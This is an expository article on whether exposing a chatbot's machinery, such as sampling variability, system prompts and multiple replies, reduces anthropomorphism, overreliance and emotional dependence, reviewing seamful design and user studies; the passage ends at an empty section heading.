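# Showing users the machinery of chatbots to reduce overreliance and emotional dependence

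## What a chat interface hides, and the idea of showing it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which have learned from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues. The usual chat window shows the model's output as one finished message from one correspondent, like a friend's message in a messaging app. Some designers and researchers want the window to also show that the model could have answered differently, how it produces its words, or simply that the correspondent is a machine. They hope users will then stop taking the system for a person, check its answers when necessary, and rely on it less for comfort.

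A single chatbot reply hides how much the answer can vary when the same question is asked again. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) asked GPT-4 the same question ten times. One of their questions was a puzzle about which of three unrelated women has an elder brother. Keira is the eldest child in her family and has a brother, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, and Olive is the youngest in hers and has a sister. The answer is Clarissa, since a youngest child's brother must be older than she is. Two of the ten replies named Clarissa first. The other eight named Keira first, but for differing reasons. Two of those eight went on to say that Clarissa has an elder brother, and one concluded that none of the women has one. In the single-reply version of the screen, participants saw four confident sentences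 in favour of Keira and no sign that other replies differed.

GPT-4 is old now, and current models rarely get a puzzle like this wrong. But they still produce text by the same basic procedure, which is partly random.

### How a model produces a reply

A model first splits text into tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a tool for looking inside models, gives the example of "Colosseum", which takes four tokens in one of Meta's Llama models. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, where each position in the text can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. It then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. After "The Colosseum is in the city of", the token "Rome" gets the highest probability.

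The software then picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 runs.

Sampling means picking the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. A setting with the name of temperature governs how much room chance gets. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

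Engineers call this function the softmax. The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the sum makes the values add up to one.

Suppose a model is about to begin its answer to the puzzle, and only three tokens are possible. The scores here are invented.

| First token | Score | Probability at temperature 1 | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keira | 3 | 70.5% | 87.9% |
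| Clarissa | 2 | 25.9% | 11.9% |
| Olive | 0 | 3.5% | 0.2% |

At temperature 1 the three exponentials are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which add up to about 28.47, so Keira's share is 70.5%. Halving the temperature doubles every score before the exponential, which gives 403.4, 54.6 and 1 and raises Keira's share to 87.9%. Someone who asks ten times has about a 3% chance of getting Keira's name every time at temperature 1, and about a 27% chance at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks the top-scoring token every time, and all ten replies begin with the same wrong name. A lower temperature makes a model more consistent, but when the top-scoring token is wrong, it also makes the error harder to notice.

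Swoopes and colleagues chose temperature 1 so that differences would appear within ten replies. They did not know what setting ChatGPT used, so their page of replies may show more disagreement than a user would have seen by asking ChatGPT the same question again.

An early draw also affects every later one. Once "Keira" is in the text, the next run starts from text that includes it, and a sentence that opens that way most often continues as a defence of Keira. This would explain the odder replies in the set, where the argument contradicts the first line. Many newer models generate working before the visible answer, so the name comes after the argument. Applications commonly collapse this working or show a summary of it.

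### What the finished message leaves out

Most immediately, a chat interface hides the other candidates for each token. In the worked example, "Clarissa" had a real chance of coming first, but a reader of the finished sentence can't know that. A reply with only ten places where two tokens were both likely is already one of 1,024 possible replies. Some of those differ only by a synonym, while others reach the opposite conclusion. This variation among replies to the same prompt is the model's sampling variability. An interface shows alternative completions when it prints some of the other words or replies beside the one the model gave. Swoopes and colleagues suspect that a user who sees only one definitive-looking reply comes to think the model has one answer and is sure of it.

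The company behind a chatbot usually puts its own instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of the user's first message. These can set the chatbot's name and tone, forbid certain subjects, or set a goal such as selling a subscription. The model processes them together with the user's words, but the window displays only the conversation.

A chatbot depends on the application around it to keep a conversation going. As Lincroft and colleagues point out, each run of the model uses only the text in the prompt and the model's weights, which are numbers fixed by training. The application therefore builds a new prompt for every message. The prompt includes the earlier conversation and, depending on the product, may also include saved notes about the user, search results or passages from uploaded files. When the conversation grows too long, the application cuts or condenses the oldest part. If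 a chatbot asks on Tuesday how the user's job interview went, the application has put Monday's messages, or a note about them, into Tuesday's prompt, though on the screen the chatbot seems to remember as a person would.

In *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, Cheng and Murthy (2026) point to features that the chat window borrows from messaging between people, such as turn-taking and artificial "thinking" delays. In their view, these features obscure the machine processes underneath and invite anthropomorphism, the attribution of human traits such as feelings, intentions or understanding to something that is not human.

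### Weiser's "beautiful seams"

Designers had terms for this kind of concealment long before chatbots. A seam is a boundary or irregularity in how a system works that its interface can hide or show. In seamful design, designers choose which seams to show so that users can understand or use them.

The term goes back to Mark Weiser, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto on what he named ubiquitous computing, in which many small computers spread through a room replace one machine on a desk. In *The World is Not a Desktop*, Weiser (1993) held that a good tool is invisible, which makes him an unlikely source for the idea of exposing machinery. People with glasses attend to what they see through them, and he wanted computers to disappear from attention in the same way.

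A year later, Weiser gave a talk to user interface researchers called *Building Invisible Interfaces* (Weiser, 1994). His slides listed "seamless" among the field's misleading concepts. He wrote that it is easy to make everything the same but hard to let each thing be itself alongside other things. His goal was "seamful systems, with beautiful seams".

The slide is terse, and the best account of what he meant comes from Chalmers and MacColl, two computer scientists in Glasgow to whom Weiser gave an example in person. *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing* (2003) retells the example, which involves a paint program and a text editor. Seamless integration forced the user to work in only one of them, or to patch the pieces together crudely. In a seamful combination, the user could paint some letters with a brush, run the editor's search-and-replace over them, and then lay a wash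 of colour over the result. Weiser's seam lay between the two tools, and its beauty was that both kept their character, without the user having to look inside either one.

### Seams as something to use

Chalmers and MacColl took the idea further. They argued that designers who want a system to be itself must accept its physical weaknesses too, and could turn them into a resource for users. For example, the bars on a mobile phone show signal strength, which a designer who wanted to hide the workings of the network might have left out, and people use them to decide when to walk to a window. People also use bad reception as an excuse to end a call, sometimes when the signal is strong. *Seamful Design*, by Chalmers, MacColl and Bell, counts this excuse among the uses of a seam. Few people miss seeing the handover of a call from one transmitter to the next, which stays hidden.

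Their most instructive example is a game, "Can You See Me Now?", which ran for six and a half hours over two days in Sheffield in 2001. Members of the public moved figures around an online map of the city while three performers with handheld computers chased them on foot through the real streets. Satellite positioning placed these runners on the map with estimated errors of 4 to 106 metres and a mean error of 12.4 metres. On the first day the runners struggled to catch people. By the second they had learned where the errors were worst, and they waited until a player wandered into an open space with good satellite coverage. One runner confirmed in an interview that this was an ambush. The 214 online players never took the errors into account. Many played too briefly to learn about them, and the shortest game lasted 13 seconds.

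Chalmers and MacColl write that this knowledge significantly changed the balance of the game. Their evidence is observation and an interview, with no comparison group, and two days of ordinary practice must also have helped the runners. The runners discovered the seam themselves during play, without a designer showing it to them. Still, the case shows how revealing a seam could help, since a map of satellite coverage would have given the runners on the first morning what they had worked out by the second day.

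The same researchers admitted to hiding a seam that they should have shown. In a museum in Glasgow, their system showed a visitor's position on a shared map as if it were exact, although the sensor was often off by half a metre or more and the displayed position jumped by up to two metres. They concluded that showing an area of possible positions might have served people better. Their colleague Steve Benford had proposed four policies for uncertain information: show only what is known to be correct, show everything as if it were correct, mark the uncertainty, or exploit it. A chat window that prints one sampled reply as plain text follows the second policy, which Benford called "optimistic".

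Chalmers and MacColl wrote that showing a system's seams is not always better than hiding them, and that some legal, medical and educational settings need a system to behave the same way for everybody. According to Lincroft and colleagues, Chalmers and Galani later added the condition that users should be able to open up a seam whenever they need to understand or alter the workings behind it, and that what they see has to be robust, simple and easy to manipulate.

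### Every interface hides and reveals

Inman and Ribes raised a more basic objection in their 2019 review of the whole discussion. In their summary, quoted in Hengesbach's *Undoing Seamlessness* (2022), seamless design values clarity, ease of use and consistency, while seamful design values configurability, the freedom of users to adapt a system to their own ends, and "revelation of complexity, ambiguity, or inconsistency". They argued that the two are not rivals, because every interface reveals some things and hides others, and a designer has to decide which seams to show.

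At every step, Llama 3 models assign a probability to each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in their vocabulary. Showing all these probabilities for a 200-token reply would mean displaying more than 25 million numbers, which nobody could read. An interface that shows ten replies, or the three most likely next words, still hides nearly everything else.

Even the ordinary chat window reveals some of the machinery. Text usually appears bit by bit, which fairly accurately reflects how the model produces one token per run. But So and colleagues think this suggests speech to users. If they are right, a visible seam can still add to the impression that a person is typing, and a designer who wants to correct that impression has to consider how people will interpret what they see.

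### Seams in explainable AI

Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people. Seamful design entered the field around 2021. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) proposed explanations that reveal what helps a user understand the system and conceal what distracts. These explanations could take the form of "what if" questions.

*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest version of this idea. It defines a seam in AI as a mismatch between the assumptions of a system's designers and the reality in which others use it. In its example, which draws on real cases of automated lending, a system rejects a loan application from Ahmed, a good customer. The system's explanation lists the features that counted in the decision, and Nadia, the loan officer, sees nothing wrong with them. But the system was last updated in 2020, when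 an applicant could have at most three active loans. New regulations raised the limit to five in 2021, and Ahmed has four. If Nadia had known that the system was out of date, she could have asked for a manual review.

The standard explanation shows why the system decided as it did, while the seam shows why it could not have taken the new rule into account. No amount of detail about the model's internal workings would have revealed this, because the fault was a mismatch between the model and the regulations. Ehsan and colleagues therefore look for seams across the whole life of a system, from data collection to daily use.

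Ehsan and colleagues also developed a procedure for finding these seams. A team imagines what could go wrong, traces each breakdown to its possible origin, and decides which of the resulting seams to show to users and which to hide. Forty-three AI practitioners and users tried it on a scenario, and Ehsan and colleagues report that it helped them foresee harms, identify the reasons behind them, and think of ways to use the information. The result is encouraging for the procedure as a design exercise, but a co-design session cannot show whether loan officers make better decisions with such information on their screens.

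In a chatbot, the seam is in a different place again. Lincroft and colleagues locate it between the interface and the mechanism beneath, because the chat window presents a single reply as if it were an adequate account of the process that produced it.

### From using a seam to loosening a bond

In the examples so far, the people who see a seam have a goal, and the seam helps them reach it. The runner wants to catch a player, and Nadia wants to treat a customer fairly. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) still gives a map of home WiFi coverage as the classic example of seamful design, and such a map has an obvious use.

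By then, a second purpose had begun to appear. *Sensible AI* (2022) recommends seamful design because smooth systems encourage people to accept a machine's output without much thought. In its hypothetical example, a doctor looking at a predicted diagnosis is prompted to view similar cases that ended in different diagnoses. The prompt gives her useful information, but it is also meant to slow her down. Swoopes and colleagues go further by showing ten replies together. They present the display as a way to counter undue trust and anthropomorphism, partly because, they argue, only a machine could produce ten answers at once.

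A design proposal by So and colleagues addresses users who treat a chatbot as a therapist, a romantic partner or even a god. It suggests interfaces that emphasise the difference between the system and a human being. Some of these would show the data, labour and energy behind a reply. The paper does not test whether such displays change users' feelings.

The worry dates back to at least 1993, when Weiser asked why a computer should be anything like a human being and complained that a computer people have a relationship with takes up too much of their attention. In his 1994 slides, he charged that the ideal of the computer as an assistant "misplaces trust", and two slides later he mentioned beautiful seams. He never connected the two ideas, and his remedy for the human-like machine was to make the computer disappear from view.

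Showing users a chatbot's machinery to reduce their dependence on it creates a difficulty that the Glasgow researchers did not have. A runner who learns where the satellites fail and catches more players will agree that seeing the seam helped. A person who is fond of a chatbot may have no task that a list of token probabilities would help with, and may not want the fondness to fade. Chalmers and MacColl could leave the choice to the user. Phone owners who liked to see the current transmitter switched the display on, and everyone else left it off. So and colleagues accept that their designs may add friction for people who did not ask for it. They argue that many users already feel another kind of friction, an unease about how common these systems have become and how few other ways there are to use them.

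## Belief in a mind, overreliance and emotional dependence: the argument step by step

Designers who want to show users a chatbot's machinery usually hope to reduce belief in a mind, overreliance and emotional dependence all at once, but these problems can occur separately. One user might see a chatbot as a tool, like a calculator, and copy down every answer. Another might think it is conscious but still look up every date it gives her. A third might know that his companion is a program and still miss it badly when the company shuts it down.

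### Three outcomes

The user who looks up the dates believes the chatbot has a mind. This goes further than most anthropomorphism, since people can call a chatbot friendly or witty without supposing that it thinks or feels. Psychologists divide the belief into two dimensions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes one that covers planning, self-control and communication, and another that covers feelings such as pain and pleasure. Someone may credit a chatbot with plenty of the first and none of the second. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) calls these dimensions "intelligence" and "experience".

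The calculator user's problem is overreliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) also studies underreliance, which means rejecting output that is right. Appropriate reliance requires avoiding both errors, so rejecting everything is not a solution. If a system is right nine times in ten, a user who rejects all its output makes nine times as many errors as one who accepts it all.

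Emotional dependence means needing the system for comfort or company to a degree that harms the user or makes its absence distressing. It is harder to pin down than reliance on a wrong answer, because nobody can say how much comfort from a chatbot is too much. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) consider turning to an AI for emotional support a problem only when it is compulsive, crowds out other people, or reduces the user's autonomy, for example because he leaves important decisions to the chatbot. They treat harm as a separate question. In 114 conversations from users of the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, they found behaviour related to emotional overreliance in 63.2% and visible harm in 10.5%.

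### How researchers measure them, and what they miss

To find out whether people believe a machine has a mind, researchers mostly ask them. In the Godspeed questionnaire, from robotics, people rate a machine on five-point scales between opposites such as "machinelike" and "humanlike". In mental-capacity ratings, people rate how capable they think a system is of, for example, planning or feeling fear.

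The answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. In the summer of 2024, Colombatto and colleagues had Americans rate ChatGPT's consciousness from 1 to 100. The median rating was 6, and 43% chose 1, "clearly does not have conscious experiences". In a study at about the same time by Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes and rated it on five-point scales. Of these participants, 75% placed it on the "conscious" side.

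The mix of countries may explain part of that gap. But Schimmelpfennig and colleagues also asked the same people, in an open question, what made the chatbot seem human or not. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, while about a third mentioned the flow of the conversation and more than a fifth the speed of the replies. When researchers use a rating scale, they supply a word that the user may never have thought of. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* suggests that some people may also be playing along, though a significant number may be sincere.

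Overreliance is easier to observe, because researchers can plant wrong answers and count how many people accept them. Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three. But participants saw the chatbot's answer before choosing their own, and each planted mistake was the most common one in search results. Some people who accepted a wrong answer would probably have made the same mistake without the chatbot.

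The switch rate avoids this problem because people answer before they see any advice. Colombatto and colleagues asked 410 people 40 questions each, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. They then showed them an answer that was presented as ChatGPT's but came from earlier participants, so that the researchers could control its accuracy. The advice contradicted people's first answer on about 39% of the questions, and they switched on 58% of those.

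That switch rate suggests heavy reliance, but it doesn't show how many switches were mistakes. This can be estimated because there were only two options, so when two answers conflicted, one had to be right. People switched on about 22.5% of all questions (0.386 × 0.583), yet their accuracy only rose from 62.7% to 63.1%. Good switches therefore outnumbered bad ones by about 0.4 percentage points, which means that almost half the switches were mistakes, with about 11.1% of all answers changing from right to wrong and 11.4% from wrong to right.

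A design that makes everyone give a first answer also prevents people from saying they don't know. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice makes people less willing to admit ignorance even when the advice is wrong. Overall accuracy can also hide the effects of trust. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted chatbots more did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. These effects cancelled out in the combined results, so trust seemed not to matter.

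Researchers also measure emotional dependence largely through questionnaires. One, the LLM-D12, separates dependence on a chatbot for tasks from dependence on it as a companion. To measure separation distress, researchers can ask users how they would feel without the system, though people may guess wrongly, or they can study a real loss. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping. Such a study shows how bad a loss can be, but not how common these reactions are, because the users who come forward may be the most upset.

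Nguyen and colleagues studied conversations instead, so their evidence doesn't depend on how well users understand themselves. But harm appears in a chat log only if the user happens to type something that shows it. Dependence also develops over time, and half of the users whose chat histories had usable dates had histories spanning a few hours or less.

### The premises

Put together, the hopes behind these designs amount to an argument with five steps, the fourth of which has two branches:

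- (1) A chat interface hides the machinery that produces the replies.
- (2) Hiding the machinery makes people anthropomorphize the system.
- (3) Showing the machinery reduces anthropomorphism.
- (4a) People who anthropomorphize less accept fewer wrong answers.
- (4b) People who anthropomorphize less depend on the system less emotionally.
- (5) The gain exceeds what users lose in usefulness and comfort.

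Premise 1 is plainly true of ordinary chat windows, which show neither the other possible replies nor the company's instructions. Premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 2, because people can keep an impression they formed for lack of information even after they get that information. If many users are like the man who misses a companion he knows is a program, premise 4b fails even if every earlier step holds.

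Exposure could also reduce overreliance without changing how much users anthropomorphize the chatbot. A user who sees several replies that contradict each other has a reason to check the answer, whether or not she thinks the system has a mind. Emotional dependence might fall in a similar way if users learned that a company had instructed their companion to keep them talking.

### Does hiding the machinery make people see a mind?

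Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described the first famous chatbot, ELIZA, in 1966. The program searched each typed sentence for keywords and rearranged it according to fixed rules. If a user wrote that she was unhappy, it could ask how long she had been unhappy. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, who can respond to almost anything with a question. Users credited it with understanding and empathy, as Capraro (2026) recounts in *LLMorphism*, and researchers still call this response the ELIZA effect.

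The case seems to support premise 2, since users saw the replies but not the rules. Weizenbaum opened his 1966 paper by saying that a program loses its magic once someone explains its workings in plain language. Ten years later, in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he described how his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months and knew that it was a program, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Her request doesn't prove that she believed in a mind, since few people want their boss to watch what they type.

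Technical training evidently doesn't stop everyone from believing that a chatbot has a mind. In *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, Reinecke describes the more recent case of Blake Lemoine, a Google software engineer whose job was to chat with the company's LaMDA model to detect discriminatory speech. He became convinced that the model was sentient.

Capraro suggests that people treat fluent language as a sign of a mind because, for most of history, only people produced open-ended, meaningful language. Freire and colleagues compare this to seeing a face in a cloud. They suspect that knowing the language comes from a computer may not stop the impression of a mind, much as knowing the face is only a cloud doesn't make it disappear. If they are right, much of the impression comes from the words themselves, which users will still see however much of the machinery a designer shows them.

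A series of experiments at Stanford in the 1990s, known by the slogan "computers are social actors", raised further doubt about whether social behaviour towards a machine involves belief at all. In the best-known experiment, from 1994, students worked through 20 facts about American culture on a desktop computer, took a test and read messages praising the computer's performance. Ten students then evaluated the session on the same computer, giving an average rating of 5.6 out of ten. Another ten did so on an identical computer in another room, and their average was 4.5. People tend to soften criticism face to face, and the students seemed to do the same for a machine, even though the program called itself "this computer" and never "I".

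The finding did not replicate when Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the experiment with 132 people. Both groups gave an average of 5.7. Heyselaar concludes that people respond this way only to technology that is new to them. But the original groups were very small, so the first result may have been due to chance. Heyselaar concedes that people today may assume that all computers share data, in which case they may have been polite on both machines. Neither experiment provides much evidence about a chatbot that converses fluently.

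*Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) reports an experiment closer to overreliance. In it, 56 students ranked twelve items by their value for survival in the desert. They then saw a computer's ranking, discussed each item with the computer and ranked the items again. The software derived its ranking from each student's own, so everyone faced the same amount of disagreement. Half the students had been told that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and these students moved closer to its ranking than the others did. Team names such as "blue team" made no difference. The students may have taken the joint evaluation as a hint to agree, but nothing in the set-up suggested that the computer had a mind.

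Nass and Moon reviewed this research in 2000 and concluded that anthropomorphism could not explain the behaviour observed. They used that term only for a sincere belief that a machine has human characteristics, and called the behaviour "mindless", meaning that people apply social habits without thinking. Later work is consistent with this. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users ascribe beliefs and goals to systems that they acknowledge have none. So people seem, at least some of the time, to respond socially to a machine without believing it has a mind. A user who thanks a chatbot may have no false belief for a designer to correct.

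In 2007, the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed a broader, three-factor theory of why people anthropomorphize. According to the summary in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), people do so when something brings knowledge about humans to mind, when they want to understand an agent, and when they want social connection.

Each factor suggests a different effect of showing users the machinery. An account of how the model works could give them something other than human psychology to reason with. Hiding the machinery should matter most for the wish to understand, because people who can't see how a system works may treat it as a person in order to predict it. But on this theory exposure could also backfire, because a user who is only more puzzled after seeing ten conflicting replies has more reason to explain them by moods or opinions. Showing the machinery can't relieve loneliness,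 so the users who most want company may be the least affected.

Some evidence links concealment to anthropomorphism. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, reviewed 27 articles and noted research suggesting that people anthropomorphize AI systems more when nobody discloses that AI is involved. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that messaging alone can also change the mental capacities people attribute to a system. Premise 2 is therefore partly right, but hidden machinery is only one of several causes of anthropomorphism, and disclosing that a machine is at work does not show people how it works.

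### Does less belief in a mind mean fewer wrong answers accepted?

Many researchers take premise 4a for granted. Reinecke writes that people are far more likely to trust anthropomorphic AI than other AI. Colombatto and colleagues tested a version of the premise by comparing each person's switch rate with their ratings of ChatGPT's mind. Besides consciousness, people rated 20 capacities from 1 to 100. Ratings averaged 59 for capacities related to intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, and 12 for those related to experience, such as happiness and fear.

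People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT switched to its answer considerably more often. Those who attributed more experience to it switched slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people may regard a machine they see as emotional as less reliable on facts. The results for consciousness were about fifty times more probable if attributing it had no correlation with switching than if the correlation was positive.

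People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious reported more trust in its advice in general, but they didn't follow it more often. If the researchers had only asked about trust, they would have concluded that belief in a mind goes with greater reliance. Regular users of social apps such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT yet took less of its advice. So there are real users like the one who believes in a mind but still looks up the dates.

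The study is correlational, so it can't establish what would happen if a display changed someone's beliefs. The advice was also no more accurate than the participants were, and all the questions were about populations. Colombatto and colleagues point out that attributed emotion may matter more when people seek advice about a relationship or their mental health, where overreliance is hardest to measure.

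Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested cause and effect in an experiment. They told 2,400 people in six countries that they would be talking to a language model, and varied how human it seemed. The most human-like version had a name, an informal tone, uneven response times and a warm manner. People rated it about 0.4 points more humanlike on the five-point scale than the least human-like version, but no more intelligent, competent or conscious. They also entrusted practically the same number of points to both versions in a game with real incentives. This fits the American results, since neither attributed intelligence nor trust changed. But the conversations were small talk about things like food, and entrusting points in a game is different from believing a wrong answer.

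Yazan and colleagues did look at wrong answers, and their results are more favourable to premise 4a. For half their participants, the chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional words. This roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with it when it was wrong. The increase for correct answers was almost as large, though it just missed statistical significance, so the warm style may have made people more likely to agree whether or not the chatbot was right. The warm style didn't significantly reduce accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong, perhaps because some people who resisted the neutral chatbot's mistake chose a different wrong answer. The experiment shows that a human-like style can increase overreliance, but it doesn't show that belief in a mind is the reason, because the researchers measured only perceived warmth and not that belief.

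All this suggests that premise 4a conflates how able to feel a chatbot seems with how clever it seems. A display that made a chatbot seem less able to feel, but just as clever, might not change overreliance. One that made it seem less clever would probably reduce overreliance, but people would also reject more good answers. Yazan and colleagues saw this trade-off in participants who thought a question was hard for the chatbot, who did better when it was wrong and worse when it was right. Checking didn't depend on the quality of the answers either, since 82 people opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. For people to rely on a chatbot appropriately, a display has to make them doubt its wrong answers more than its right ones.

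## Showing varying answers and alternative completions

A model tends to give conflicting answers to questions it often gets wrong. Showing users those conflicts could therefore lead them to doubt its wrong answers more than its right ones. Engineers already use this idea to measure uncertainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes methods that run a prompt several times and check how well the replies agree.

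Designers can show several full replies side by side, so that a user sees whether the chatbot might have answered differently. They can mark statements within a single reply that contradict each other. They can also shade the words to which the model gave a low probability, or list the words it might have produced instead. Researchers have tested multiple full replies and word shading with users. The best evidence on contradictions within a reply comes from people who had to notice them without any marking.

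### Two replies or three

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) first examined how replies differ. They asked ChatGPT 20 questions, sometimes rewording a question or asking whether the first answer was correct, and compared 60 pairs of replies. Most often, one reply only rephrased the other. Some replies added or changed details, and some gave a different main answer.

The researchers then asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. After answering, people read one, two or three passages by an AI assistant that the researchers named Infomigo. Each passage named either the United Kingdom, which is right, or Germany. All the passages made similar arguments, crediting the country's universities and research institutions, so readers had little to judge the answers by except what they already knew. In a pilot study, only about a fifth of people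 gave the right answer.

People who saw conflicting passages rated the AI's capacity about 0.16 standard deviations lower, a small drop that appeared with both two and three passages. Some said an assistant that gave two answers to one question couldn't understand the subject well, while others still found its reasoning sound.

The results for comprehension are less clear. Average scores were about the same whether the passages conflicted or not. Conflicting passages were associated with better scores only after Lee and colleagues adjusted for other differences, such as the share of correct passages and which passage came first. Even then, the benefit appeared for people who read two passages but not for those who read three. One reader of two passages said that the differing answers "made me think more about what the text was saying".

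The comprehension scores also partly measured whether readers got the facts right. They rose with the share of correct passages, so someone who perfectly understood an incorrect passage about Germany seems to have lost marks for doing so. This partly explains why a third passage didn't help. Many readers went with the majority answer, and one was confident "because Germany came out twice out of the three passages". Lee and colleagues also suspect that three passages were too much text to compare carefully.

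The researchers resampled their data to estimate what would happen with models that are right between 50% and 98% of the time. Showing two passages improved comprehension at every level of accuracy. Showing three reduced it, although the harm disappeared as accuracy approached 100%. They therefore recommend showing one reply when a model is right more than 90% of the time and two when it is less accurate. The order also matters, because people did worse on the main question when the first passage was wrong.

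### Doubt that falls on right and wrong answers alike

Lee and colleagues also counted how many people switched from their own first answer to the AI's. When three passages conflicted, the researchers treated the majority answer as the AI's. Adding up their figures gives the following switch rates.

| What people read | AI's answer was right | AI's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (94.7%) | 18 of 19 (94.7%) |
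| Only those with three passages that agreed | 11 of 12 (91.7%) | 8 of 9 (88.9%) |
| Three passages, one of which disagreed | 27 of 38 (71.1%) | 11 of 16 (68.8%) |

When the passages agreed, nearly everyone adopted the AI's answer, as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. A single dissenting passage made people much less willing to switch to the AI's answer, but no better at telling which answers to doubt. The switch rate fell by 24 percentage points for right answers and 26 for wrong ones. Among people who read three passages, which is the fairest comparison, it fell by 21 and 20 points respectively.

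These groups are small. Only 16 people with a right first answer saw a majority of passages give a wrong one, so their true switch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 86%. A range that wide could easily hide a real difference between right and wrong answers. The results also come from a single question about Nobel laureates. Two conflicting passages have no majority, so there is no switch rate for the display that Lee and colleagues recommend.

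Scepticism can still be useful even if users doubt right and wrong answers equally. In the experiment, the researchers made conflicting replies equally common whether the majority answer was right or wrong. If a real model's replies conflict more often when it is wrong, users will see more warnings when they need them.

Suppose a model answers questions that have two options, and each reply has a 70% chance of being right, whatever the question. If a user asks each question twice, both replies will be right 49% of the time, both will be wrong 9% of the time, and they will conflict the other 42%. If she accepts an answer only when the replies agree, about 84% of the answers she accepts will be right. She can then look up the questions on which the replies conflict.

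### Ten replies at once

Swoopes and colleagues tested a larger display on 19 people at their university, nearly all of them graduate students. Each participant considered one question throughout the session, either the puzzle about Keira, Clarissa and Olive or a question about the invention of the light bulb, the density of Jupiter or work-life balance. Everyone saw one GPT-4 reply, a page of ten replies, and another page of ten with similar sentences in the same colour. After each display, they filled in questionnaires about workload, trust and how human the system seemed.

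The number of replies had no significant effect on any of these. But a study of 19 people can reliably detect only a difference of roughly two thirds of a standard deviation or more, and a change of layout would probably have a smaller effect. Most participants also studied computer science, and on average they had little tendency to attribute minds to non-human things, so seeing ten replies could hardly reduce an impression that few of them had to begin with.

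Even the workload scores didn't rise, although ten replies take longer to read than one. Swoopes and colleagues suspect that some participants didn't read the replies closely. The instructions may also have weakened the display. One argument for the display was that only a machine could produce ten answers at once, but participants had to imagine asking the question on ten separate occasions, and a person could also give ten answers that way.

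The interviews suggest that people can react to the same display in opposite ways. One participant, who saw conflicting answers to the puzzle, concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another saw varied facts about the light bulb and thought the system must be knowledgeable, whether or not all the facts were true. A third trusted ten pieces of advice on work-life balance more than one, because there was always something in them to approve of. Variety may therefore fail to make people more critical, since a user can pick the advice she wanted to hear and still feel that the chatbot supports her.

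Neither experiment measured emotional dependence. The trust questionnaire that Swoopes and colleagues used covers personal attachment to a system, but an hour with one factual question or one piece of advice can't show whether a lonely user would come to need a chatbot less.

### When the replies agree on a mistake

Showing several replies helps only with errors that vary between replies. A systematic error appears in all or nearly all of them, because every reply comes from the same model. For example, if a misconception was common in the training text, asking again may only repeat it.

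The following table compares two imaginary models that are each right 70% of the time overall. The first, from the earlier example, has a 70% chance of being right on each question. The second always gets the same 70% of the questions right and the other 30% wrong.

| Model | Both replies right | Both replies wrong | Replies conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors vary from reply to reply | 49% | 9% | 42% |
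| Errors are systematic | 70% | 30% | 0% |

A user of the systematic model never sees its replies conflict, so if she accepts every answer on which they agree, she accepts everything and is wrong 30% of the time. Asking more times wouldn't help, though it might well make her more confident. Real models fall between these extremes, and a user can't tell from the screen which kind of error she faces.

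The puzzle about Keira is a real, milder example. A reader who tallied the first lines of GPT-4's ten replies would choose the wrong woman by eight to two. Counting the conclusion of each reply's argument instead gives a tie, with four for Keira, four for Clarissa and two for nobody, so even a careful vote wouldn't settle the question.

Agreement among the replies also gave some participants a reason to stop checking. All ten replies about the planets correctly said that Jupiter is denser than Saturn. One participant said that if the main answer stayed the same, "I wouldn't even check Google". Another took the agreement as a sign that the model was drawing on a reliable source. But ten replies with the same mistake would have reassured them just as much.

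The problem also affects software that turns agreement between answers into a score. *SpanUQ* (2026) presents a tool that estimates the uncertainty of individual claims in a reply, and warns that measures based on consistency give their lowest uncertainty when a model repeats the same false claim in every sample. Such a score would direct users away from the errors that are hardest to notice.

### Contradictions inside one reply

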